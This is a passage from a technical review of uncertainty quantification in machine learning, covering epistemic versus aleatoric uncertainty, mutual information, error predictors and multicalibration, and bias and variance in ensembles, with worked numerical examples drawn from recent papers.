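The best reply is that excess risk is defined for a given input. Vashurin and colleagues use "reducible" to mean reducible by improving the predictor while the available information stays fixed. Once the input x is fixed, the true label probabilities given x are fixed too, and so is the split. Developers usually know what input a deployed system will receive, which settles the choice of x in most cases. There may also be a minimum level of noise that remains whatever input is chosen. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* distinguishes noise that is irreducible for a chosen model from noise built into the underlying theory, as in fundamental physics. That minimum is of little help with medical records or photographs, where most of the noise probably comes from missing information.

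### More data need not reduce epistemic uncertainty

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove, and measure it with mutual information. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the definition and the measure can conflict.

Young's construction has two regions of inputs. In region 0, every label is a fair coin flip. In region 1, label 1 has probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and a single hidden coin flip, J, decides which for the whole region. All training data come from region 0, but the learner has to predict a label in region 1. The learner is given the whole set-up except the outcome of J.

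The learner's best prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. If the learner knew J, the entropy would be 0.325 nats, so the mutual information between the label and J is 0.368 nats. Labels from region 0 have the same distribution whatever J is, so the mutual information is still 0.368 nats after ten million of them. A single label from region 1 lowers it to 0.146 nats, and ten lower it to at most 0.006 nats on average.

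The inconsistency theorem uses a version without noise, in which every label in region 1 equals J. All 0.693 nats of uncertainty are then mutual information, and the measured noise is zero. But no amount of training data reduces this uncertainty, so by the definition it is not epistemic. If there are only two categories, it must be noise, which contradicts the measurement. No classification can therefore satisfy both the definition and the measure in every case.

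Young concludes that reducibility depends on which data one is able to collect, and proposes three classes:

- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even if the learner knows J.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the training distribution.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from another source.

In the version with noise, the three values are 0.325, 0 and 0.368 nats. A hospital model trained only on adults may be in a similar position for children if more adult records would provide no information about how children differ.

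The result can hold even if the training data include some examples from region 1. If one training example in a thousand comes from there, the mutual information eventually falls to zero, but on average at least a quarter of it remains after 780 examples.

Some observations even increase the measure. Suppose the label and J are independent fair coin flips. Knowing J would not help predict the label, so the mutual information is zero and all 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the label count as noise. A sensor then reports whether the two coins match. The report alone does not help predict the label, but anyone who also knew J could work it out. The mutual information therefore rises to 0.693 nats and the noise falls to zero, although the learner predicts no better or worse than before.

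Young also finds increases with ordinary training data. In an experiment with Gaussian processes, the mutual information at an input outside the training range rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of training examples grew from 2 to 32. This is compatible with Xu and Raginsky's proof that the minimum excess risk never rises with more data, because J identified only which of two families of curves was correct, while the learner was also uncertain about the curve itself. If the unknown includes the curve, the mutual information cannot rise. So even the direction of the change depends on which unknowns the researcher counts.

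Rügamer (2026) shows in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* that uncertainty about a network's weights can persist even when the data fully determine the function it computes, because many settings of the weights give the same function.

Defenders of the usual definition can say that "reducible" was not meant so literally. Most researchers would probably say that some possible data would remove epistemic uncertainty, and region 1 supplies such data. Jimenez, Juergens and Waegeman, in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, use a still broader sense that also covers a better model specification or a different learning algorithm. Young accepts that a broader reading removes the contradiction, but points out that reducibility then depends on what data one is allowed to collect, which is the point of the three classes.

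Young adds that common practice still follows the literal definition. Researchers often validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows, but a correct estimate would fail that test in the two-region case. Trained ensembles can pass it for the wrong reason, because their members may all converge on 0.5. Young also warns against responding to high epistemic uncertainty with more samples from the same distribution. This is less convincing as a complaint about active learning, because many active learning algorithms request a label for the uncertain input itself. In the two-region case, that would be a label from region 1, which is what the learner needs.

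### Mutual information as a measure of ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues ask whether mutual information behaves as a measure of ignorance should. They state six axioms for measures computed from the learner's second-order distribution, or belief:

- Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the learner is certain of the label probabilities.
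- Epistemic and total uncertainty are greatest when the belief is uniform, so that all label probabilities are equally plausible.
- Spreading the belief out without changing its mean does not lower epistemic or total uncertainty. In a strict version, it raises both.
- Moving the belief toward even odds without changing its shape does not lower aleatoric or total uncertainty. This axiom also has a strict version.
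- Moving the belief without changing its spread leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

Mutual information violates the third axiom. If a learner considers every probability of label 1 from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the mutual information is 0.193 nats (0.28 bits). A second learner has ruled out every probability except 0 and 1, which it considers equally plausible, but the mutual information is 0.693 nats (1 bit), the maximum for two labels. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

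It violates the last axiom as well. A uniform belief on the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 gives 0.027 nats, and one on the equally wide interval from 0.45 to 0.85 gives 0.030. (Wimmer and colleagues report a larger difference, but their figure for the second interval, 0.08 bits, should be about 0.043.)

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. A learner with no data arguably has the maximum possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If the two maximums are equal, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives a noise estimate of zero, even when the labels are coin flips. Noise estimates also change with the learner's knowledge. When Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles on growing portions of CIFAR-10, the estimated noise started high and then fell, although the images were no clearer.

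Alamri and colleagues reply that these axioms are requirements on the loss function. Mutual information measures distance by KL divergence, in which a given change in probability counts for more near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Squared loss instead gives the variance of the beliefs, which is the same for both intervals. The loss therefore determines which of the two measures to use.

Changing the loss does not fix the violation of the third axiom, since the variance is 0.083 for the uniform belief and 0.25 for the two-point belief. But this ordering is correct for estimating expected excess risk. Both learners predict 0.5, and the one with the two-point belief is certain to be as far from the truth as possible, while the one with the uniform belief may be close to it.

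The axioms also conflict with each other. The uniform belief becomes the two-point belief if the weight on each probability θ moves to the ends of the interval, a share θ to 1 and the rest to 0. This spreads the belief out and keeps its mean at 0.5. Under the strict version of the fourth axiom, the two-point belief must then have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform one, which the third axiom forbids. Wimmer and colleagues report that mutual information violates the fourth axiom too, but their example compares beliefs with different means. When the mean stays the same, spreading the belief out can only raise mutual information, because entropy is concave.

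Their argument does show that a measure of excess risk is a poor measure of how many possibilities a learner has ruled out. Some applications may need to measure how many have been ruled out. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that ordinary probability distributions may be unable to represent complete ignorance.

### Starting from the decision

Other critics would stop dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) that researchers use these two words for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric" may refer to randomness in the training data, randomness in the test data, or the average entropy of the plausible models, and these can all differ.

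They start instead from a decision and its loss function. A learner with beliefs p_n after n examples chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under those beliefs, and that lowest expected loss, h(p_n), is its uncertainty. For squared loss it is the variance, and for log loss the entropy. The next question is how much m further examples would reduce it:

expected reduction = h(p_n) − E[h(p_{n+m})]

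The average is over the data that a particular collection policy would produce, so the answer depends on that policy as well as on the loss and the learning method. Letting m grow without limit splits the uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts. Nobody has unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction for a realistic m.

This handles Young's example. The learner's uncertainty about a label in region 1 is 0.693 nats. The expected reduction is zero if the policy samples only region 0, 0.222 nats if it samples one label from region 1, and 0.368 nats if it samples unlimited labels from region 1. But this reduction is not the same as excess risk. A model that can output only 0.5 has no reducible uncertainty under any policy, although its excess risk in the 0.9/0.1 example is 0.368 nats.

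In this framework, mutual information only estimates the long-run reduction in predictive uncertainty, and the estimate can be bad when data are scarce. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it on simple models that were certain to find the true distribution eventually. Mutual information was closer to the information that the next observation would give about the parameters than to the long-run reduction. They suggest this is why it works well in active learning, where the algorithm plans only a step or so ahead. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) report that the best strategies for active learning and for detecting unfamiliar inputs do not match the usual epistemic scores.

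Alamri and colleagues keep the two terms but deny that any formula is epistemic in itself. They propose specifying the loss and the modeling scenario first, then decomposing the subjective risk to derive the uncertainty measures. The subjective risk is the reversed loss described earlier, in which labels come from the model and the true probabilities are the forecast. Suppose two ensemble members predict 0.9 and 0.1 when the true probability is 0.9. The subjective risk is 1.204 nats whether the developer deploys one member at random or the average of the two.

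| What the developer deploys | Bias | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member at random | 0.511 | 0.368 (epistemic) | 0.325 |
| The average | 0.511 | none | 0.693 (aleatoric) |

If the developer deploys the average, there is no uncertainty about which member to use, so the 0.368 nats of disagreement become part of the entropy. Alamri and colleagues also derive a decomposition over random training sets in which disagreement among members is subtracted, because diversity can help a combined ensemble.

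The counterargument is that excess risk is still well defined under both proposals. Bickford Smith and colleagues define a "discrepancy", the expected loss of acting on the model's beliefs minus the expected loss of acting on a reference distribution. If the reference distribution is the true one, the discrepancy is the excess risk. They keep it separate from uncertainty because a model's beliefs cannot guarantee its accuracy, and they call for testing against outside data.

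Alamri and colleagues get the change of labels by scoring the true probabilities against the model's beliefs. Under ordinary log loss, the expected excess risk is still 0.368 nats for the average and 0.879 nats for a random member, as before. Subjective risk is the same in both cases, so it does not reflect this difference, which would matter to the developer.

### What survives once the terms are fixed

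Alamri and colleagues write that Sale, Kotelevskii and co-authors (2026) defend the distinction and attribute its problems to the limits of current mathematical frameworks. Excess risk makes this defense precise. For a given predictor, loss, input and population of cases, the average excess risk is a single number. The following table gives it for the model that always predicts 0.5.

| Loss | Does the input identify the half? | Population | Average excess risk |
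|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Yes | All 0.9/0.1 inputs | 0.368 nats |
| Log loss | No | All 0.9/0.1 inputs | 0 |
| Wrong guesses | Yes | All 0.9/0.1 inputs | 0.4 |
| Log loss | Yes | Half 0.9/0.1 inputs, half coin flips | 0.184 nats |

The axioms don't count against this definition, because it compares a prediction with the true label probabilities without referring to the learner's beliefs. The dispute over whether disagreement is epistemic also stops mattering once the developer specifies which predictor will be deployed.

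The objection about inputs is right to the extent that an estimate of excess risk is incomplete unless it specifies the input x. The same network can have different excess risks for different choices of x, and x is sometimes hard to specify. A chatbot that can ask a follow-up question partly controls its own input, so its developer has to decide whether to measure excess risk before or after the user answers. A hospital that could order another test faces a similar choice.

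A stronger form of Young's objection still holds, because excess risk can be well defined yet impossible to learn from the available data. Predictions in region 1 affect the average excess risk only if the population of inputs the system will meet includes that region. Suppose it does, and a predictor gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 there. Its excess risk in region 1 is zero if J came up one way and 1.758 nats if it came up the other way, and the developer cannot find out which from any test on data from region 0.

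## Whether a second model can know more than the first

Once the developer has fixed the loss, the input and the population, excess risk is a definite number. An error predictor must estimate it from the same kind of data the first model had, with one label per input. The average of its predictions only repeats the held-out loss, so any new information must come from how those predictions vary between inputs. But a model that outputs probabilities already implies a prediction of its own loss at every input, so the error predictor helps only where its predictions are more accurate than the implied ones.

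### Self-entropy as the baseline

If a model gives label 1 a probability of 0.6 and that probability is right, its expected log loss is the entropy of its prediction, 0.673 nats. This is the model's self-entropy, and computing it takes no extra data or training. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, use it as the baseline, so an error predictor has an advantage if it predicts the loss with lower mean squared error than self-entropy does.

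The size of the possible advantage depends on what information the error predictor receives. Gollakota and colleagues consider three levels of access: the first model's prediction alone; the prediction and the input; and the prediction, the input, and a representation of the input, such as the activations in a network's hidden layers.

An error predictor that sees only the first model's prediction can predict that model's loss better than self-entropy does only if the first model is miscalibrated. Suppose the first model gives label 1 a probability of 0.99 on inputs where the label is 1 only 90 percent of the time. Its self-entropy is 0.056 nats but its average loss is 0.470 nats, and an error predictor trained on held-out losses will learn to predict 0.470. If the first model is calibrated, its average loss at each predicted probability equals its self-entropy, so no function of the prediction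 can do better.

### Why beating self-entropy exposes a calibration failure

Calibration averages over everyone who receives the same prediction. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that this may not be good enough for a patient who wants to know their risk of a disease. Multicalibration is stricter because it requires calibration within every subgroup in a large collection, for instance among women over 60 and among smokers, as well as in the whole population.

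More generally, weight functions c(x) can replace the subgroups, giving some inputs more weight than others or negative weight. The multicalibration error is then the largest value of |E[(y − p)c(x)]| over the collection of weight functions, where p is the predicted probability of label 1. Auditing a model means searching for a weight function that makes |E[(y − p)c(x)]| large.

Gollakota and colleagues prove that an error predictor with an advantage over self-entropy reveals a failure of multicalibration, and that any such failure can be turned into an error predictor with an advantage. The proof starts from an identity for labels of 0 and 1, which holds for log loss and every other loss that rewards honest probabilities:

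ℓ(y, p) = H(p) + (y − p)H′(p)

H(p) is the self-entropy and H′(p) is its slope, which for log loss is ln((1 − p)/p). At a prediction of 0.6 the slope is −0.405, so the loss is 0.673 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.511 nats for label 1 and 0.673 + 0.6 × 0.405 = 0.916 for label 0.

Let g(x) be the error predictor's output minus the self-entropy. Expanding the squares gives

advantage = 2E[(y − p)H′(p)g(x)] − E[g(x)²]

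The first term is twice the calibration error under the weight function c(x) = H′(p)g(x), and the second can only reduce the advantage. If the advantage is 0.02, this calibration error is therefore at least 0.01. Conversely, if an audit finds a weight function of this form with a calibration error of α, and g never exceeds 1 in absolute value, then rescaling g to maximize the right side gives an advantage of at least α². So predicting a model's loss better than the model does is about as hard as auditing it for multicalibration.

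Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two datasets, using 13 subgroups in one and 15 in the other. They trained six families of base models and four kinds of error predictor. Error predictors tended to improve more on self-entropy when the base model had a larger multicalibration error. The results are shown in plots without numerical values, so they are better evidence for the direction of the relation than for its strength. The 13 or 15 subgroups are also far fewer than the patterns an error predictor could search.

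*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) extends the result to a loss that counts wrong predictions. A selective classifier answers only the inputs it ranks as safest, and the paper argues that the quality of this ranking depends on how well the model can predict its own mistakes.

### A case in which the subtraction reverses the order

An error predictor's advantage over self-entropy shows that the first model has made a mistake, but it does not give the size of the excess risk. Suppose half of all inputs have label 1 with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, and the model predicts 0.6 for both. The model is calibrated because 60 percent of all labels are 1. An error predictor that can tell the two groups apart learns the expected loss for each.

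| Log loss, in nats | 0.9 group | 0.3 group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.551 | 0.795 | 0.673 |
| Self-entropy | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Loss minus self-entropy | −0.122 | 0.122 | 0 |
| True noise | 0.325 | 0.611 | 0.468 |
| True excess risk | 0.226 | 0.184 | 0.205 |

Using self-entropy as the noise estimate gives a negative excess for the 0.9 group, even though that group has the larger excess risk. The labels in that group are more predictable than the model's probabilities imply, so the model's loss there is lower than its self-entropy. The sign of the difference shows whether the model is underconfident or overconfident, and both are errors.

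The last column shows zero because the average loss of any calibrated model equals its average self-entropy, so this subtraction always gives a total excess of zero. Wizgall and colleagues used a constant noise estimate equal to the held-out loss in their benchmark, which gives the same figures in this example. Replacing negative estimates with zero, as Sanderink does, would make the 0.9 group look perfect.

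The reversal depends on the loss. Under squared loss, both groups have an excess of 0.09, but subtracting the model's own estimate from the loss gives −0.06 for the 0.9 group and 0.06 for the 0.3 group. Under zero-one loss, which counts wrong guesses, the model guesses label 1 for everyone. Its excess error is then 0 in the 0.9 group and 0.4 in the 0.3 group, and the subtraction ranks the groups correctly.

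The error predictor's output does contain the correct answer in this case, but the developer has to extract it differently. Solving the identity for the true probability gives

estimated probability = p + (e − H(p)) / H′(p)

where e is the predicted loss. For the first group this is 0.6 + (−0.122)/(−0.405) = 0.9, and for the second it is 0.3. The developer can then compute the entropies of these probabilities and subtract them from the predicted losses, which gives the true excess risks of 0.226 and 0.184.

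If e is perfectly accurate, this figure is a lower limit on the average excess in each group the error predictor can distinguish. If half the inputs in the 0.9 group always had label 1 and the other half had it with probability 0.8, the group's average excess would be 0.301 nats. An error predictor that could not distinguish the two halves would still lead to an estimate of 0.226 nats.

### Predictions at which the loss carries no information

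At a prediction of 0.5, the slope H′(p) is zero, so the log loss is the same whichever label occurs. Predicting the error of a model that always predicts 0.5 therefore reveals nothing about that model, whatever features are used.

When the prediction is near 0.5, the information is present but has little effect on training. The loss differs between the two labels by the size of the slope, which is 0.405 nats at a prediction of 0.6 and 0.04 at 0.51. An error predictor fitted by squared error therefore gives an error in the probability at 0.51 about one percent of the weight it gives an equal error at 0.6. The formula for the estimated probability also divides by the slope, so an error of 0.01 nats in the predicted loss shifts the estimate by 0.025 at a prediction of 0.6 and by 0.25 at 0.51.

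Training the second model on the signed error y − p instead of the loss avoids the problem. In the 0.9/0.1 case, this error averages 0.4 in one half and −0.4 in the other, so an ordinary regression that can tell the halves apart could find the difference. A direct audit for multicalibration uses signed errors, so it is a better tool than loss prediction for a developer who wants to find missed patterns.

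With three or more labels, the loss can be uninformative at other predictions too. Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The true label is equally likely to be the first or second on half of the inputs, and the first or third on the other half. The second and third labels each give a loss of 1.386 nats, so the expected loss is 1.040 nats in both halves and equals the self-entropy. The true noise is 0.693 nats, so an error predictor would miss the entire excess of 0.347 nats.

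### Using the error predictor to repair the first model

A developer who can compute the estimated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 has little reason to keep predicting 0.6. Replacing the old predictions lowers the average loss from 0.673 to 0.468 nats. The new self-entropies, 0.325 and 0.611, equal the losses of the two groups, so the error predictor no longer has an advantage. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* makes the related point that calibration alone does not guarantee a low loss, but multicalibration over a rich collection of subgroups does.

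If a model outputs probabilities, an error predictor with an advantage finds excess risk that the developer could remove immediately. The excess risk that remains after this repair comes from patterns the error predictor missed, and its output doesn't show how large that risk is. A second network of the same size, with the same inputs and a similar amount of data, may well miss the same patterns as the first.

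The argument applies most directly to two-headed models, in which one network predicts both the label and its own expected loss from the same hidden layers. If the loss output predicts loss better than self-entropy does on new data, those layers contain information that the label output should have used. The advantage may persist because training stopped early or because the label output memorized its training examples, but it is a reason to improve the label output.

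Repairing the first model is not always practical. It may belong to another company, or the developer may need to know where to collect data before the next round of training. In either case, an error predictor is useful even if its advantage over the first model later disappears. Lahlou and colleagues designed DEUP mainly for learners that retrain repeatedly.

The argument is also weaker for regression. A model that predicts a temperature of 20 degrees, without a variance, gives no estimate of its own loss. If an error predictor correctly estimates that the mean squared error at that input is 4, and the measurements have no noise, the true value could be 18 or 22, so the developer knows the size of the error but not how to correct it. Several of DEUP's successes were in noise-free optimization problems like this, and the equivalence with multicalibration does not count against them.

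### When extra information changes the result

A second model can predict the first model's errors better if it has information that the first lacks. Suppose the first model correctly predicts a probability of 0.6 given a patient's written record, but an unrecorded symptom separates patients with that record into a group with probability 0.9 and a group with probability 0.3. An error predictor that uses the symptom will beat self-entropy by the same margin as before. But the first model's excess risk relative to the record is zero, so the error predictor's advantage now measures what the hospital would gain by recording the symptom.

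Missing information has the opposite effect. Sanderink points out that an error predictor trained on several market regimes learns the average risk across them. If the 0.9 and 0.3 groups were two such regimes, and neither model's inputs distinguished them, the predicted loss would be 0.673 nats in both.

A stronger model can help without any new inputs, because it may find patterns in x that the first model cannot represent. Its predictions can then stand in for the true probabilities, and some tests use a larger language model this way. In *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026) consider a system that can answer with a weaker model, pass the query to a stronger one at a cost, or abstain at a fixed penalty. In their main analysis the stronger model gives the true probabilities, so passing on a query removes exactly the weaker model's excess risk.

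Suppose the cheap model predicts 0.5 for every query, consulting the stronger model costs 0.2 nats and abstaining costs 0.6.

| What the labels are like | Answer with 0.5 | Consult the stronger model | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 0.693 | 0.893 | 0.6 |
| Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.525 | 0.6 |

The best action is to abstain in the first case and consult the stronger model in the second. An error predictor outputs 0.693 in both cases, so it can't guide the choice. Peale and colleagues say estimates of total loss are not enough for this decision, and use a calibration set with several labels per input to separate the aleatoric and epistemic parts.

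Their guarantee compares the system with the best one that takes the same action on all inputs with the same low-compute prediction, so the system may still choose the wrong action for some individual inputs. In their experiments, the method helped when excess risk and noise were not too strongly correlated. In some settings it did not do significantly better than simpler methods, which makes sense because total loss is a good guide to excess risk when noise and excess risk rise together.

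### Why single labels do not reward honest uncertainty

Another approach trains one network to output a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over label probabilities. In evidential deep learning, for example, the network outputs the parameters of this distribution and is trained with one label per input. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that the usual training losses do not reward accurate estimates of the network's epistemic uncertainty.

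The simplest of these losses draws a probability from the reported distribution, scores it against the label, and averages over the draws. If a coin has landed heads eight times in ten, a learner has the same broad posterior as in the earlier example of eight ones in ten labels. Reporting that posterior gives an average loss of 0.546 nats per flip on the observed data, while reporting complete certainty that the probability is 0.8 gives only 0.500. Log loss is convex, so the average loss over a spread of probabilities is always at least as high as the loss at their mean. The network therefore does best by reporting certainty, however many flips it has seen.

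Many methods add a penalty, with a weight λ, for reports that differ from a uniform distribution. The penalty prevents complete certainty, but its weight then determines how uncertain the network appears. If a network is trained with log loss on unlimited flips of a fair coin, and the penalty applies to every flip, its best report is the posterior that a Bayesian would have after 1/λ evenly split flips. The standard deviation of that report is 0.25 at λ = 1 and 0.05 at λ = 0.01, however much data the network has seen. Bengs and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of losses, too large a weight prevents the report from converging to the truth and too small a weight produces false certainty.

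Their simulations only partly fit these theorems. They measured the spread of the best report by its entropy, which ranges from 0 for certainty to 9.97 for a uniform distribution. For a fair coin and a weight of 1, the entropy fell from 9.6 after ten flips to 3.2 after 100,000. An ordinary posterior narrows at about that rate, which suggests that the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole dataset instead of to every flip. The weight still had a large effect. After 100 flips, the entropy was 0 with a weight of 0.00001, 6.5 with 0.1 and 9.7 with 10.

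Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether some other loss could work. None can fully succeed with single labels. Suppose one learner is sure that a coin is fair, and another is sure that it always lands the same way but thinks either side equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on a single flip, so for any given report, a loss that compares the report with one flip has the same expected value for both learners. The same reports are therefore best for both, and no loss can make honesty the only best choice for each of them.

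The 2023 paper's theorem for classification also states that, under certain conditions, an honest report cannot even tie for best, which appears too strong. The squared error of the distribution's mean meets the first of the paper's two alternative conditions, yet under this loss an honest report ties for best with every other report that has the same mean. The weaker conclusion, that an honest report cannot be the only best one, is enough to rule out learning the spread from single labels in this way.

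Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data, which contain only labels, while a second-order distribution describes probabilities. They argue that data on the probabilities themselves cannot exist, because each input has one fixed true probability, and that learning this kind of uncertainty therefore requires a Bayesian prior. Pairs of labels offer an alternative to a prior if the second-order distribution describes how true probabilities vary among inputs that the model treats alike. For example, the two coin learners make different predictions about pairs.

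A network can also learn a second-order distribution from a constructed target. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) points out that the impossibility result covers losses on single labels, and that training a network to match a reasonable target distribution is a different task. If the target were the spread of an ensemble's predictions, for example, the network would inherit the ensemble's errors. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) tests evidential methods against a reference distribution, but cautions that this distribution should not necessarily be treated as the true epistemic uncertainty.

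### DEUP's reply

Lahlou and colleagues answer the 2022 criticism in one sentence of their discussion of learners that choose their own data. They say that making the error predictor depend on the training dataset as well as on x addresses the concern.

Bengs and colleagues describe DEUP as a separate approach, and their theorems do not cover it. DEUP trains an error predictor on actual losses to output a single number, the expected loss. Squared error is lowest on average when the prediction equals the expected loss, so training does not reward false certainty.

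The reply does address a narrower complaint by Bengs and colleagues, that the right amount of uncertainty depends on how much data the learner has seen and a loss on a single label does not account for this. DEUP's density and variance features supply some of that information, so its estimates can fall as data accumulate. But this applies only to the version that uses such features, since with a fixed dataset the basic procedure trains the error predictor on x alone.

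The reply does not show how to separate excess risk from noise, although knowing the dataset helps with part of the problem. If the noise is the same at similar inputs, but the predicted loss is 0.38 nats where training examples are scarce and 0.33 nats where they are plentiful, then at least 0.05 of the 0.38 nats was avoidable.

Error from misspecification does not show up as a loss that falls with more data, because a model that can output only one constant has the same loss however much data it receives. Lahlou and colleagues proposed DEUP largely to catch this kind of error, but when labels are noisy, a second model conditioned on the dataset still needs an independent estimate of the noise.

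## When all ensemble members make the same mistake

Disagreement among an ensemble's members can be used to estimate excess risk directly, without a separate noise estimate. This estimate misses errors that all members share. If every member predicts 0.5 for inputs with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their disagreement, measured by mutual information, is zero, but the excess risk is 0.368 nats. How serious this is in practice depends on how much of their error members usually share and whether other methods can detect it.

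### Noise, bias and variance

Imagine repeating the whole training process many times, with a fresh dataset and a new random seed each time. Let f be the resulting prediction at one input, f̄ its average over the repetitions, and μ the true mean of the label. The excess risk under squared loss is (f − μ)². If one writes f − μ as (f − f̄) + (f̄ − μ), squares it and averages over the repetitions, the cross term vanishes, so

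expected loss = σ² + (f̄ − μ)² + E[(f − f̄)²]

Expected squared error is the sum of the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Bias is the error shared by all repetitions of training, and variance comes from the error that changes between them. The squared bias and the variance add up to the expected excess risk.

Disagreement depends only on the members' predictions, not on μ. For two independently trained members, the average squared difference is twice the variance. Shifting every prediction by the same amount therefore changes the bias but not the disagreement.

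Log loss has a similar split. If p is the true distribution and q the prediction from one training run, then

E[KL(p‖q)] = KL(p‖q°) + E[KL(q°‖q)]

where q° is the geometric mean of the predictions, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The bias is KL(p‖q°) and the variance is the other term. Jimenez, Juergens and Waegeman use the general form, which covers every loss that rewards honest probabilities, in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*. The table applies it to three ensembles of two members, for an input whose label is 1 with probability 0.9.

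| Members' predictions | Bias | Variance | Average excess risk of a member | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.879 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.758 | 0 | 1.758 | 0 |

Mutual information differs from the variance here because it compares the members with their ordinary average, but both are zero when the members agree.

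Using the ensemble's average prediction makes the mismatch worse. Under squared loss, the average of M independently trained members has an expected excess risk equal to the squared bias plus 1/M of the variance. In a large ensemble, almost all the remaining excess risk is squared bias, while the disagreement still measures the variance that averaging has removed. The Bayesian argument for disagreement relies on the assumption that the truth is drawn from the same distribution as the members, which makes the squared bias equal to the variance on average. Without that assumption, the two need not be similar.

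### How a shared error passes for noise

A shared error can also distort the ensemble's noise estimate. When the true probability is 0.9 and all members predict 0.5, the ensemble estimates the total loss correctly but counts the 0.368 nats of excess risk as noise. If all members confidently predict 0.1 instead, the noise estimate happens to be correct at 0.325 nats, but the actual loss is 2.083 nats. The remaining 1.758 nats appear in neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic estimate.

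In regression, the usual training method pushes bias into the noise estimate. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the loss is lowest when the variance output equals the average squared distance between the labels and the predicted mean. That distance includes any error in the mean:

expected variance output = σ² + (f̂ − μ)²

Suppose the true mean temperature is 18 degrees with a noise variance of 1, and every ensemble member predicts 20. Their variance outputs then tend toward 5, so the ensemble estimates the noise variance as 5 instead of 1 and the epistemic uncertainty as 0 instead of 4.

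Jimenez and colleagues show the effect on artificial data with a single input x between 0 and 1. The true curve is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), and the noise has variance x⁴. Below x = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven cycles with almost no noise (the variance is 0.0016 at x = 0.2). Above 0.4, the curve is smooth and easy to learn, but the noise variance grows to 1. A good method should therefore give high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high noise on the right.

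On the left, the members of a deep ensemble of ten networks all missed the swings in the same way, which Jimenez and colleagues attribute to regularization (techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely). The ensemble's noise estimate there was far too high and its epistemic uncertainty was low. As the training set grew from 50 to 100 to 500 examples, the noise estimate improved on the right but stayed too high on the left. The epistemic uncertainty fell even though the predicted curve was still wrong.

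### Ensembles also miss part of the variance

Because Jimenez and colleagues generated the data themselves, they could measure the true variance. They drew 20 new datasets, trained ten networks on each with different seeds, and computed the variance over all 200 networks. The table compares this variance with the epistemic uncertainty that various methods estimated from a single dataset.

| Method | 100 training examples | 500 training examples |
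|---|---|---|
| Reference variance | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

With 100 examples, the deep ensemble captured about a sixth of the variance. Varying only the seed leaves out the variance that comes from which dataset was drawn. The ensemble's average bias was 0.147, which implies a mean squared bias of at least 0.022, three times the uncertainty the ensemble estimated.

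Jain and Bates found that the seed accounts for most of the variance on their four tasks. But their comparison reweighted a single dataset, and an ensemble trained on resampled data did no better than the deep ensemble here. The bootstrap may therefore understate how much predictions would change with new data. Their tasks were very different from the ones here, though, and they had far more examples.

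Jimenez and colleagues write that all the methods they evaluated give estimates below the reference, but their figures for 100 examples include three exceptions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior, and the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around one good set of weights, gave values 50 to 100 times too high. Jimenez and colleagues attribute such high values to a failure to learn the data. These values undermine their advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty.

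### Disagreement depends on how the networks train

Young proves two theorems about ensembles, one for training that leads every member to the same solution and one for training that allows many solutions.

The collapse theorem covers networks that learn from many simulated problems. In Young's two-region case, each problem has its own hidden coin flip J, and the networks must predict a label in region 1 from data in region 0. The best prediction is 0.5. As training brings each ensemble member closer to this unique optimum, the disagreement between members tends to zero, but the mutual information between the test label and J remains 0.368 nats because it is a property of the problem.

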